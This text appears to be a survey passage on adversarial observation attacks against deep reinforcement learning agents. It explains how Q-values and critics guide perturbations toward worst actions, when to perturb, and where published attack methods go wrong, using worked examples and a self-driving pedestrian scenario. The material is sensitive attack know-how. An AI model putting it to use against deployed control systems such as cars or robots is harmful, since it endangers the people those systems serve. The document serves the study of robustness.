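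MAD's effect varies just as widely on newer robot policies. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) tested it on policies trained with soft actor-critic, which trains a policy together with a network that estimates Q-values. The return fell from 10,985 to 3,288 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and from 6,583 to −27 on Ant, but only from 3,199 to 3,194 on the one-legged Hopper. Ant has 111 inputs to Hopper's 11, and its budget was twice as large. The Ant policy was also fragile to random noise, which cut its return to 996 within the same budget.

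*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) is harder to compare with the Atari results. In the system it studies, a DQN chooses the questions and a second network predicts whether the patient will die within four years. Liu aimed the attacks at the final prediction, not at the choice of questions or the return, and FGSM reversed 33% of the correct predictions on average. Because only two predictions are possible, changing one always produces the other, so untargeted and targeted attacks are equivalent here. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.1 to 2.0 on inputs scaled from −1 to 1, and the largest could move a questionnaire answer from one end of its range to the other.

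## Using Q-values to steer the policy toward its worst action

When a policy has more than two actions, an untargeted attack does not control which other action replaces the preferred one, and the replacement often does little harm. An attacker who can read a DQN's Q-values can instead target the action with the lowest Q-value.

Lin and colleagues had already steered victims to their lowest-ranked action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) added a formal definition, a loss function and a way to check each perturbation before using it. They define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst possible action in its current state, meaning the action with the lowest Q-value. The definition assumes that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal. They note that this holds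 for tabular Q-learning with unlimited training, but that nobody has proved it for neural networks in general.

### One network, two readings

The attacker uses the victim's Q-values for two purposes, each with a different input. To predict the victim's action, the attacker feeds the perturbed observation ŝ into the network and finds the action with the highest Q-value, which is how the victim chooses. To estimate how much harm that action will do, the attacker feeds in the true observation s and reads the Q-value of the same action, because the environment carries out the action from the true state.

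For a single decision, the attacker's problem is therefore:

minimise over ŝ in B(s) the value Q(s, a(ŝ)), where a(ŝ) is the action with the highest Q(ŝ,a)

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. The attacker shifts the obstacle's apparent position, so the robot heads for a space that falsely looks empty. The robot chooses this heading because its Q-value is high at the false observation, but its Q-value at the true state is low because the robot will collide with the obstacle.

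### Sampling noise and scoring it

The simplest attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, which they call naive, needs no gradients. At each decision, the attacker:

1. records the Q-value of the victim's best action in the true state;
2. adds random noise to the observation and finds the action the victim would then take;
3. looks up that action's Q-value in the true state;
4. keeps the noisy observation if this value is the lowest so far.

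The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then shows the victim the observation it has kept. The scoring in steps 3 and 4 lets the attacker discard noise that leaves the action unchanged and, among the rest, prefer noise that leads to a worse action.

The victim was a Double DQN. An ordinary DQN tends to overestimate Q-values because the maximum in its training target favours estimates that are too high. A Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the next action with the current network and taking that action's value from the frozen copy. The attack likewise uses the current network to predict the victim's action and the frozen copy to score it.

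In the experiments, the noise on each input was uniform between −ε/2 and ε/2. Pattanaik and colleagues state their budget in the L2 norm, and with four inputs the largest possible noise has an L2 norm of √4 · ε/2 = ε.

### Adding a gradient

Random noise takes no account of which inputs matter. The gradient-based attack gets a direction from the loss

J(ŝ) = −log p(a_w|ŝ)

Here a_w is the worst action in the true state, and p is the softmax of the Q-values. Targeted FGSM reduces this loss, with a_w as the target.

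The attack computes the gradient of J once, at the true observation, and scales it to an L2 length of 1. It then tries random step lengths in the opposite direction and scores each resulting observation as the naive attack does. The printed algorithm takes ε as an input but leaves it out of the step, so an attacker has to multiply each step by ε to stay within the budget.

Trying several step lengths helps because the gradient is accurate only near its starting point. As the perturbation grows along a straight line, the victim might switch from its preferred action to the worst action, and then to a third action that does little harm. Always taking the longest step would produce the third action, whereas scoring each length finds one that produces the worst action.

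In another version, which Pattanaik and colleagues call stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. It takes as many steps as the other attacks take samples, and it uses the final observation without scoring it. The victim may still take its preferred action in response to that observation, even if one from an earlier step would have changed its choice.

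Everett and colleagues use the same loss in a single step of targeted FGSM, also without scoring. Their ε is a list with a separate limit for each input. A robot's inputs can include positions, angles and forces, so one limit for all would make little sense.

### What the optimality theorem proves

Pattanaik and colleagues present a short proof that minimising J gives the optimal attack. The logarithm always increases with its argument, so the ŝ that minimises J is the one that maximises p(a_w|ŝ).

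The argument is correct, but the conclusion depends on their definition of an attack, which measures success by the probability of the worst action. Since a DQN doesn't sample its actions from the softmax, raising the worst action's probability has no effect until that action becomes the most probable. Everett and colleagues define the ideal false observation as one that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, and they note that there may be no such observation within the budget.

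An example with two inputs and three actions shows what can go wrong. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 0 in the true state, and the Q-values are:

Q_A = 1

Q_B = 0.9 + x₁

Q_C = −x₁ + 6x₂

In the true state, the victim takes A, which has a Q-value of 1. Switching to B would lower the value by 0.1, and switching to C, the worst action, would lower it by 1. The softmax probabilities of A, B and C at a temperature of 1 are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16.

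Suppose an L-infinity limit lets each attack change each input by at most ε. Untargeted FGSM raises −log p(A), whose gradient is (0.24, 0.97), so it changes the inputs by (+ε, +ε). The attack aimed at C lowers −log p(C), whose gradient is (1.24, −5.03), so it changes them by (−ε, +ε). Both attacks increase x₂, which makes C more likely. Only the untargeted attack increases x₁, which makes B more likely and C less likely.

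| Attack | Observation | Q_A | Q_B | Q_C | Action taken | Its value in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | A | 1.0 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.12 | (0.12, 0.12) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.60 | B | 0.9 |
| Aimed at C, ε = 0.12 | (−0.12, 0.12) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 | A | 1.0 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.15 | (0.15, 0.15) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.75 | B | 0.9 |
| Aimed at C, ε = 0.15 | (−0.15, 0.15) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.05 | C | 0.0 |

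At ε = 0.12, the attack aimed at C doubles the probability of C from 0.16 to 0.32. No other perturbation within the budget raises it further, so this attack is optimal by the theorem. But the victim still takes A and loses nothing, while it loses 0.1 under the untargeted attack. At ε = 0.15, the probability of C is only slightly higher, at 0.37, but C now has the highest Q-value. The victim loses 1.0 under the attack aimed at C, ten times as much as under the untargeted attack.

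The untargeted attack starts to work once ε exceeds 0.1, and the attack aimed at C starts to work once ε exceeds 1/7 (about 0.143). Between these budgets, an attacker who aims for the worst action achieves nothing. Above 0.225, the choice of loss no longer matters because the untargeted step also makes C the top action.

The theorem fits better if the victim samples its actions from the softmax probabilities. Without an attack, the average true value of the sampled action is 0.80. At ε = 0.12, the untargeted attack lowers it to 0.71 and the attack aimed at C lowers it to 0.65. Even against such a victim, an attacker might do more damage by making the second-worst action very likely than by making the worst action as likely as possible, if the attack can raise the worst action's probability only slightly.

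### What scoring adds

Scoring a perturbation measures the true value of the action the victim will take, which the attacker wants to be low. The loss J only supplies a search direction. In the example, scoring both candidates lets the attacker choose the better one at either budget. At ε = 0.12, the untargeted perturbation leads to an action worth 0.9 and the one aimed at C leads to an action worth 1.0, so the attacker uses the untargeted one. At ε = 0.15, the values are 0.9 and 0, so the attacker switches to the one aimed at C.

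The Q-values are useful only if the attacker reads them at the true state. At (0.12, 0.12), the victim takes B because B appears to be worth 1.02. An attacker who read B's value at this false observation would see an increase from the original 1.00, conclude that the perturbation had helped the victim, and discard it. The same mistake would rule out the perturbation that leads to C, which appears to be worth 1.05 but is worth 0 in the true state. The victim always picks the action with the highest Q-value at the false observation, so that value indicates how good the false situation looks.

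Scoring candidates can't find an action that none of them produces. If the attacker tries only steps of up to ε = 0.15 in the untargeted direction, every candidate leads to A or B. Random noise covers more directions but may rarely hit the right one. If the attacker samples uniformly from all observations within the budget of 0.15, one sample in six leads to B and one in 432 leads to C. A hundred samples will almost certainly include B but will include C only about a fifth of the time, whereas a gradient aimed at C finds it in one step.

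The example also depends on the norm. FGSM changes both inputs equally, although the untargeted loss is four times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. Under an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient, which points mostly along x₂ and so raises C much faster than B. The untargeted attack leads to C once the budget exceeds 0.179, compared with 0.165 for the attack aimed at C. Moving x₁ alone by just over 0.1 makes the victim take B, a smaller perturbation that both attacks miss but random noise with scoring can find. Pattanaik and colleagues used an L2 budget, so the choice of loss may have mattered less in their experiments than the L-infinity example suggests.

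### Results on cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues compared their three attacks with Huang and colleagues' attack on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent loses 1 for every step until the car reaches the top or 500 steps have passed. The researchers scaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and divided each return by the victim's average return without an attack.

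On both tasks, the gradient-based attack with scoring did the most damage to the Double DQN. Naive sampling came next, ahead of SGD and the attack of Huang and colleagues. Pattanaik and colleagues plot the comparison as curves and describe the ranking in words but give no table of returns, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked Q-learning agents that use radial basis functions instead of a deep network. These agents compute Q-values as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on fixed points. They resisted the attacks better than the Double DQNs did. The researchers suggest that the cause is the shape of the functions that deep networks learn. Their networks learn functions made of straight pieces joined at sharp bends, while the bumps change smoothly. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

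The good result for naive sampling may not carry over to policies that take images as input. A modest number of samples covers most directions in mountain car, which has two inputs, and cart-pole, which has four, but an Atari screen has 28,224. If the network were linear and every input mattered equally, uniform random noise on cart-pole would typically shift an output by 29% as much as a gradient-aligned perturbation with the same limit per input. On an Atari screen, the figure would be about 0.3%. Almost every random sample would then leave the victim's action unchanged, so scoring the samples would rarely find a worse action.

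### The loss or the scoring?

The best attack differs from that of Huang and colleagues in two ways, because it aims at the worst action and it also scores its candidates. The four attacks fill only some of the combinations:

| Direction of the perturbation | Without scoring | With scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Absent from the comparison | Naive sampling: second |
| Away from the preferred action | Huang and colleagues: behind both scored attacks | Absent from the comparison |
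| Towards the worst action | SGD: behind both scored attacks | Gradient-based attack: first |

Naive sampling, which uses no loss function, beat SGD, which follows the loss aimed at the worst action. On these two tasks, scoring candidates was therefore more useful than following the loss without scoring them. The gradient-based attack beat naive sampling. Both attacks score their candidates, so the gradient must also have helped.

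That contribution need not come from aiming at the worst action. On cart-pole it can't, because the agent has only two actions. Call the preferred action 1 and the other action 2, so that p(2) = 1 − p(1). The untargeted attack moves along

p(2) · (∇Q(s,2) − ∇Q(s,1))

and the attack aimed at action 2 moves along

p(1) · (∇Q(s,2) − ∇Q(s,1))

The two gradients differ only by a positive factor, so they point in the same direction, and scaling them to a fixed length or taking their signs makes them identical. The gradient-based attack takes its softmax from the frozen copy of the network, which could change the direction slightly, but the loss cannot explain why this attack did better on cart-pole than that of Huang and colleagues. It probably did better because it tries many step lengths and checks which ones change the action.

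Mountain car has three actions (push left, push right or do nothing), so the choice of loss could matter there. Measuring its effect would require adding scoring to the attack of Huang and colleagues and comparing the result with the gradient-based attack. Pattanaik and colleagues did not include that combination, so their comparison is stronger evidence for using Q-values to check perturbations than for using them to pick a target.

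The attacks also use different amounts of computation. FGSM needs one gradient per decision. The gradient-based attack needs one gradient plus a run of the network for each candidate, while SGD needs a new gradient at every step. Part of the advantage over FGSM may therefore come from a more extensive search. Search effort cannot explain why SGD did worse than the other attacks, since it took as many steps as they took samples.

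### Policies with a separate critic

A policy that controls a robot's joints chooses from a continuous range of actions, so an attacker can't list them all and pick the one with the lowest Q-value. Some training methods, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), still provide a way to compare actions. DDPG trains an actor μ(s), which outputs the action, together with a critic Q(s,a), which estimates the action's value. After training, the actor controls the robot alone, but an attacker who has kept the critic can use it to score perturbations.

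Pattanaik and colleagues adapt both sampling attacks to DDPG. In the naive version, the attacker adds random noise to the observation, runs the actor to get the action μ(ŝ), and reads Q(s, μ(ŝ)) from the critic. In the gradient version, the attacker no longer needs a softmax or a named target, because it can follow the critic's value downhill. The gradient that Pattanaik and colleagues use has two terms:

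∇Q(s, μ(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂μ/∂s)

The first term measures how the value would change if the robot were really in a different state. The second measures how the value would change if a different observation led the actor to a different action. An attack on observations can only affect the action, so the calculation should leave out the first term.

Zhang and colleagues identified this error. The original attack scores its candidates at the true state, as it should, but it looks for them along a gradient that treats the false observation as real. Zhang and colleagues correct it by fixing the critic's state input at the true state s⁰ and changing only what the actor sees:

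sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η · proj[ ∇ Q(s⁰, μ(sᵏ)) ]

The gradient is with respect to sᵏ, η is the step size, and proj keeps the observation within the budget. After K steps, the attacker feeds the final observation to the actor. Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful than the original.

An example shows how the extra term can mislead the attacker. Suppose that near the true state s = 0 the critic is Q(s,a) = 3s + a and the actor is μ(s) = 1 − s. Without an attack, the actor chooses a = 1, which is worth 1. The original gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so the attacker lowers the observation. With a budget of 0.2, the actor receives −0.2 and chooses 1.2, which is worth 1.2 in the true state, so the attack improves the victim's choice. The corrected gradient is −1, so the attacker raises the observation to 0.2, and the actor chooses 0.8, which is worth 0.8.

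If the attacker scores its candidates, it will at least avoid the perturbation that helps the victim. All steps in the original direction lead to actions worth more than 1, so the attacker will reject them and leave the observation unchanged. But it won't learn from the scores that the harmful perturbations lie in the opposite direction.

The extra term can dominate when the actor is well trained. DDPG trains the actor to choose the action that the critic rates highest. If this succeeds and the best action isn't at the edge of the allowed range, the chosen action is a maximum of Q, where ∂Q/∂a is zero. The original gradient then consists entirely of the extra term. The corrected gradient is zero at the true observation, so the attacker needs to take a random first step, as in the MAD attack, to reach a point where the gradient is nonzero.

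According to Zhang and colleagues, the corrected attack leads to the worst action if the critic is perfect. Even then, the attacker can cause only actions that the actor would choose at some observation within the budget, and gradient descent may stop before it finds the worst of them. An imperfect critic may also be least reliable for the bad actions that the attack depends on.

Many actors output probabilities for their actions, so the attacker can't be sure which action will follow. It can then average the true-state values over the actions the actor might take:

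minimise over ŝ in B(s) the sum Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s,a)

An integral or an average over samples replaces the sum when actions are continuous. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses an objective of this form but maximises it, with critics that estimate either reward or the penalty for breaking safety rules. The probabilities come from the false observation and the values from the true state. For a DQN, which puts all its probability on one action, the formula reduces to the one-decision problem that scoring addresses.

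### Why a low state value is the wrong goal

PPO and TRPO usually train a critic that estimates only a state value V(s), the expected return from state s when the policy chooses the actions. Such a critic takes no action as input, so it can't compare the actions available in the true state. To include PPO in their tests, Zhang and colleagues extended the critic attack by searching for the false observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). They explain that this objective doesn't match an attack on observations, and against a PPO policy on Walker2d the attack did less damage than random noise.

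V(ŝ) estimates how well the victim would do if it were really in the situation it sees. This can differ completely from what the attacker needs to know, which is how well the victim will do if it takes the action suited to that situation while still in the true state.

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian, and an attacker can either leave the scene alone or make the road look empty. Making the road look empty is the harmful choice, because the car would keep going. But an empty road has a high state value V, because the car can expect a safe and quick journey, so an attacker who minimises V would leave the pedestrian in view and the car would brake. If the road really were empty, the attacker might add a false pedestrian because that scene has a low value, but this would only make the car slow down.

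The three-action example shows the same result numerically. A DQN that acts on its highest Q-value has V(ŝ) = max Q(ŝ,a). Q_A is 1 at every observation, so V can never fall below 1, its value in the true state. The victim switches to B or C only if that action's Q-value rises above 1, so every successful attack in the example raises V, which the attacker is trying to minimise.

Liu and colleagues make the same point about attacks that raise safety costs. If the attacker perturbs one observation and then stops, the expected cost from state s is the average of

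c(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)

where V now estimates future cost and c is the cost of the transition. The victim chooses a on the basis of ŝ, but the next state s′ follows from a and the true state s. Liu and colleagues note that this average generally differs from V(ŝ), because V(ŝ) assumes that the next state follows from ŝ.

The formula also shows how an attacker could use a state-value critic correctly. With a simulator, the attacker could try each action from the true state, observe the reward and the next state, and add γV(s′) to the reward. The average result for each action is Q(s,a), which the attack needs. An attacker without a simulator has to learn a Q-function. Liu and colleagues trained separate Q-critics for reward and cost, because the version of PPO they attacked had neither. Zhang and colleagues trained a Q-function for the finished policy on recordings of its play. They computed each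 training target using the action the victim took next, so the learned values reflect how that policy behaves afterwards, including its mistakes.

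## Using gaps between Q-values to decide when to perturb

Forcing the worst action does little harm when every action is about equally good. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent playing Pong. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle, and the agent has no clear preference between moving up and moving down. A perturbation at this step does not affect the score. At step 84, the ball is close, and the agent strongly prefers to move up. A perturbation that makes it move down causes it to miss the ball.

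The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state estimates the most return an agent can lose by taking a single wrong action there. An attacker can perturb only the steps where this difference is large, which makes the attack harder to detect.

### The strategically-timed attack

Lin and colleagues begin with the full problem. Let b_t be 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 otherwise, so that the victim observes s_t + b_t δ_t. The attacker chooses every b_t and δ_t to minimise the expected return, with at most Γ perturbed steps. An episode of 100 steps has more than 10³⁰ possible timing patterns before this limit applies, and each perturbation changes the observations that follow. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the full problem with a rule that looks at one step at a time:

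perturb when c(s) ≥ β, where c(s) = max p(a) − min p(a)

For a DQN, p is the softmax of the Q-values at T = 1, and for A3C it is the policy's action probabilities. When c(s) reaches the threshold β, the attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner method to steer the victim to its least-preferred action. Lowering β makes the attack more frequent, but an attacker who wants exactly Γ perturbations has to find the right β by trial and error.

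In 2017, Lin and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. They tried a range of thresholds β for each game and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack, so the 25% figure depends on choosing β well.

He and colleagues obtained a less favourable result on Breakout, where the DQN scored 34 under FGSM at every step and 58 under the strategically-timed attack. They attribute the weaker results of timed attacks to the difficulty of locating critical frames and setting a threshold. But when the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute policy, the DQN scored lower under the timed attack (68) than under FGSM (118). FGSM is untargeted and the timed attack is targeted, so neither comparison isolates the effect of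 timing.

### Thresholds depend on the reward scale

The three-action victim from the previous section has Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, so at T = 1, c is 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.28. If the game's designer multiplies every reward by ten, the Q-values become 10, 9 and 0, and c rises to 0.73. The actions keep the same ranking, and the worst one still reduces the return by the same share, but an attacker with β = 0.5 would perturb this step only after the change. Raising T to 10 would bring c back to 0.28, but the attacker has to know the scale of the Q-values to choose that temperature.

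Large Q-values also make the rule less selective. With only two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, the formula simplifies to c = tanh(Δ/(2T)). At T = 1, a difference of 10 gives 0.9999, and a difference of 100 gives 1 to many decimal places. The attacker can then hardly use c to distinguish a state where the wrong action loses 10 units of expected return from one where it loses 100.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by ranking the gaps. Their attack, SHIFT, uses the plain difference

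w(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

and compares it with the differences at all previous steps. An attacker who wants to perturb a share ξ of the steps does so when w(s) is in the top ξ of these differences and the number of attacks so far is below ξt. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the attacker picks the same steps. The share ξ also limits the number of attacks in advance.

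The running limit can lead the attacker to waste perturbations on harmless moments. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, ξ is 25%, and all the critical moments fall in the last 25 steps. If the attacker has used every perturbation allowed up to step 75, it can perturb only about six of the critical moments.

SHIFT needs the victim's policy and Q-values. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce false frames. These frames can change the content of a scene, for example by removing a pedestrian, and the changes do not have to stay within a small norm budget. The table gives average returns over ten runs for an undefended DQN. The last column divides the loss from attacking 25% of the steps by the loss from attacking every step.

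| Task | No attack | Every step attacked | 25% of steps attacked | Share of the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | Over 99% |
| AirSim, a driving simulator | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 64% |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 44% |
| Doom, a shooting game | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 | 5% |

Perturbing a quarter of the steps is enough in Pong but not in the other three tasks. In Freeway, the chicken can probably still make progress during the unperturbed steps. The figures do not show how much the ranking contributes, which would require a comparison with perturbing a random quarter of the steps.

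These results are for SHIFT-O, which shows the victim the true frame between attacks. SHIFT-I keeps showing generated frames between attacks so that the victim sees a consistent false sequence, so its nominal attack rate understates how often the attacker interferes. At a nominal rate of 25%, SHIFT-I reduced the Doom return to −326, about the same as the −318 at a rate of 100%.

### When the best actions tie

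A large gap between the best and worst actions is useful only if the attack can produce the worst one. Suppose the Q-values are 10, 10 and 0. Then c is 0.50, well above the 0.28 in the earlier example, but an untargeted perturbation may move the victim from one of the best actions to the other without lowering its expected return. Such ties occur in practice. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, point out that Pong's six actions produce only three different moves.

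Ties also distort the softmax gap. With Q-values of 10, 8 and 8, c is 0.68, while with 10, 10 and 0 it is 0.50. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore select the first state, where the worst action is 2 below the best, and skip the second, where it is 10 below. The plain difference ranks the two states correctly for an attacker who can force the worst action. For an untargeted attack, the gap between the best and second-best actions is a better guide, since the second-best action often replaces the preferred one. That gap is 2 in the first state and 0 in the second.

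In the attack from *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker has one L2 budget for the whole episode and considers only actions whose Q-values are a set amount below the best. It uses PGD to search for perturbations that would produce these actions, then induces the most harmful one it can with the available budget. If it can't induce any of them, it shows the true observation and saves its budget. PGD stops as soon as the victim's choice changes, which avoids using a larger perturbation than necessary.

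### Attacking when the state value is high

Kos and Song perturb a frame when the critic's estimate of the state's value, V(s), exceeds a threshold, because they want to disrupt the agent when it is close to earning a reward. The attacker needs the policy's weights to compute FGSM perturbations and the critic to obtain V(s), but doesn't need Q-values.

Kos and Song tested the rule on an A3C agent playing Pong, with ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 1.4. The attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode. For comparison, they perturbed every tenth frame regardless of its value, or about 125 frames per episode. The value-based attack was much more effective, although they show the returns only as curves. Both attacks used the same kind of perturbation on nearly the same number of frames, so this comparison isolates the effect of timing better than comparing a timed attack with an attack at every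 step.

A state can have a high value even when the next action doesn't matter. If three actions are each worth 10, the state has a value of 10, but every action is equally good. If they are worth 1, 0 and −10, the state has a value of only 1, but the worst action is worth 11 less than the best. An attacker using a value threshold of 1.4 would perturb the first state but not the second. In Pong, the value should be high just after the ball has passed the opponent, when no move can change who wins the point. A value threshold also depends on the reward scale, and it has to change if every Q-value rises by the same amount, even though the gaps stay the same.

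### The variance of Q-values

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes the variance of a state's Q-values as a measure of its importance. It claims to prove that attacking the state with the higher variance leads to a lower expected return. The proof starts from an attack on a single step m, which lowers the return by

γᵐ ( Q(s_m, a_m) − Q(s_m, â_m) )

where a_m is the action the victim would have taken and â_m is the one it takes under attack. If this difference is larger in one state than in another, attacking that state does more harm, apart from the effect of discounting.

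The proof assumes that a higher variance comes with a wider range of Q-values and a larger loss from the attack, but neither is necessarily true. Suppose one state has Q-values of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another has 12, 6, 6 and 0. The variances are 33.3 and 24, so the rule ranks the first state higher. But the second state is the better target whether the attack forces the worst action or the runner-up. Forcing the worst action lowers the Q-value by 10 in the first state and 12 in the second, and forcing the runner-up lowers it by 0 in the first and 6 in the second.

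Discounting creates another exception, which appears in the proof. A high-variance state may come so late that its discounted loss is smaller than the loss from an earlier, low-variance state. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10 that comes 200 steps later counts as only 1.3.

In the experiments, the attacker uses the variance to choose which frames to compute the perturbation from, not to decide when to attack. It watches the first k frames, selects the 20% with the highest variance, averages their gradients to compute one perturbation, and adds it to every later frame. With k = 60, for example, it computes the perturbation from 12 frames and attacks every step after the 60th. This is meant to reduce computation. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate gradients by querying the victim with slightly altered images, which takes 14,112 queries for a single 84 by 84 frame. It needs the network's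 outputs for these queries, including the Q-values.

On TORCS, a car-racing simulator, perturbations computed from high-variance frames lowered the return more than those computed from low-variance frames. The returns appear only as curves. The result suggests that high-variance frames are useful for computing a reusable perturbation, but the experiment did not test whether they are the best moments to attack.

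### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose moments by predicting what will happen after an attack. In their critical point attack, the attacker considers every way of forcing the victim's next N actions and predicts the state M steps ahead, assuming that the victim chooses its own actions after the first N. It attacks if

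|T(s′_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})| > Δ

where s′ is the predicted state with the attack, s is the predicted state without it, and T measures danger. For TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker forces one steering action and looks three steps ahead, comparing 200 steering angles. In one example, no angle at step 36 would move the car far enough from its predicted path, so the attacker waits. At step 64, it finds an angle that should put the car in danger by step 67, and it attacks.

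Besides the victim's network, the attacker needs a model that predicts the next state, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 20 million frames, and a suitable T for each task. Their formula takes the absolute difference, so an attack that moves the car from 0.8 to 0.1 units from the centre scores the same as one that moves it from 0.1 to 0.8. This flaw matters little if the car normally stays near the centre.

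The critical point attack needed two perturbed steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the strategically-timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout for a similar effect. In TORCS, the critical point attack needed one step, compared with about 80 of 400 steps for the timed attack. The returns again appear only as curves.

The counts for Pong seem to refer to a single point. Six steps made up 9% of the total, which implies a run of about 67 steps, much shorter than a full game. Kos and Song's 120 frames cover a whole episode, which is also about six frames per point if their agent lost all 21 points. The timed attack cannot handle continuous steering, so for the TORCS comparison Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained an A3C policy with a fixed set of steering angles and ran both attacks on it.

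The TORCS experiment also shows that the timed attack can choose poor moments. It tended to come on a straight stretch of road, while the critical point attack tended to come on the approach to a corner, where the car was less stable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight and therefore strongly prefers one action, even though a mistake there is not critical. The timed attack used A3C's action probabilities, which measure how strongly the policy prefers an action but not how much reward the agent would lose by taking another.

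Sun, Zhang and colleagues also train a second policy, the antagonist, to avoid writing T by hand. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. At each step, the antagonist decides whether to attack and which action to force. It needed three perturbed steps in Pong and Breakout and between one and five on four simulated robots. Training it requires access to the environment and its rewards, but no separate model to predict what happens next.

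*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on teams of agents that predicts, for each possible starting step, the total fall in Q-values over several steps of attack. It then chooses starting steps at random, with a higher probability for those with larger predicted falls. Two steps with the same one-step gap can therefore receive different probabilities if a continued attack would do more damage from one than from the other.

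## What a one-step Q-value leaves out: later attacks and other harms

A DQN's Q-values assume that the agent will choose its best action at every later step. An attacker who perturbs every observation prevents the agent from doing so. The action with the lowest Q-value may therefore be the wrong one to force, because another action can lead to a state where the next perturbation does much more damage. The most important harm may also be something other than a low return.

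### An example with two steps

Suppose an episode has at most two steps and no discounting. In the first state, the victim can choose L, which ends the episode with a return of −1, or R, which gives no reward and leads to a second state. There, one action gives +2 and the other gives −10. Without an attack, the victim would choose the action that gives +2, so its Q-values in the first state are −1 for L and +2 for R, and it prefers R.

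A Q-guided attacker forces L, and the episode ends with −1. An attacker who plans ahead leaves the first observation unchanged, so the victim chooses R, and then forces the action worth −10. Both attackers perturb one observation, but the one who plans ahead lowers the return by 12 and the Q-guided one lowers it by only 3.

The performance difference lemma gives the same totals. Forcing L lowers the return by 2 − (−1) = 3, and forcing the bad action in the second state lowers it by 2 − (−10) = 12. The Q-guided attack picks the action that lowers the return most in each state, but it ignores how that action affects which states come next.

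A timing rule can avoid this error. The gap between the best and worst Q-values is 3 in the first state and 12 in the second, so an attacker with a threshold of 5 would wait for the second state and then force the −10. But this works only because the victim goes to the second state on its own. If the first state also had an action S that ended the episode with +3, the victim would prefer S and never reach the second state, however long the attacker waited. Forcing the worst action in the first state would still give −1. To get −10, the attacker would have to force R, which is neither the best nor the worst action, and then interfere again in the second state.

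An untargeted attack might follow this route by accident. If it pushes the victim from S to the runner-up, R, and then away from the +2, the return is −10. A cruder attack can therefore do more damage than a Q-guided one, even when the Q-values are exactly right and every perturbation works.

One-step Q-values rank the actions correctly if the attacker perturbs a single observation and then stops, or if later perturbations will reduce the victim's return by about the same amount whatever it does now. The ranking becomes unreliable when some actions lead to states that are much easier to exploit than others.

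### Q-values for a victim under attack

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat the attack as its own decision problem. The attacker's actions are false observations, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. In principle, any method that solves ordinary decision problems can then find the best attack.

Write W(s,a) for the expected return when the victim takes action a in state s and remains under the strongest attack afterwards. For a DQN, Q and W differ only in what happens at the next state:

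Q(s,a) = expected value of r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

W(s,a) = expected value of r + γ · min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of W(s′,a(ŝ′))

Here a(ŝ′) is the action the victim takes when it sees ŝ′. In the two-step example, W is −1 for L and −10 for R, so the worst action is R, which the victim already prefers.

Russo and Proutiere show that the attacker's value for showing ŝ in state s is −W(s,a(ŝ)) when the rest of the attack is optimal. An attacker who knew W could use it in place of the Q-values in Pattanaik and colleagues' scoring procedure. Russo and Proutiere describe the earlier gradient attacks as a first-order approximation of an optimal attack, because those attacks rely on the policy or Q-values of an unperturbed agent.

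Qiaoben and colleagues make a similar criticism. They say that Q-guided attacks rest on the "pessimistic" assumption that the attacked policy's Q-values are close to those of the victim without interference. This is pessimistic for the attacker because it implies that the attack will achieve little. The assumption is least accurate for the most successful attacks. If an attack changes a Pong score from 21 to −21, Q-values for normal play poorly predict what happens under the attack.

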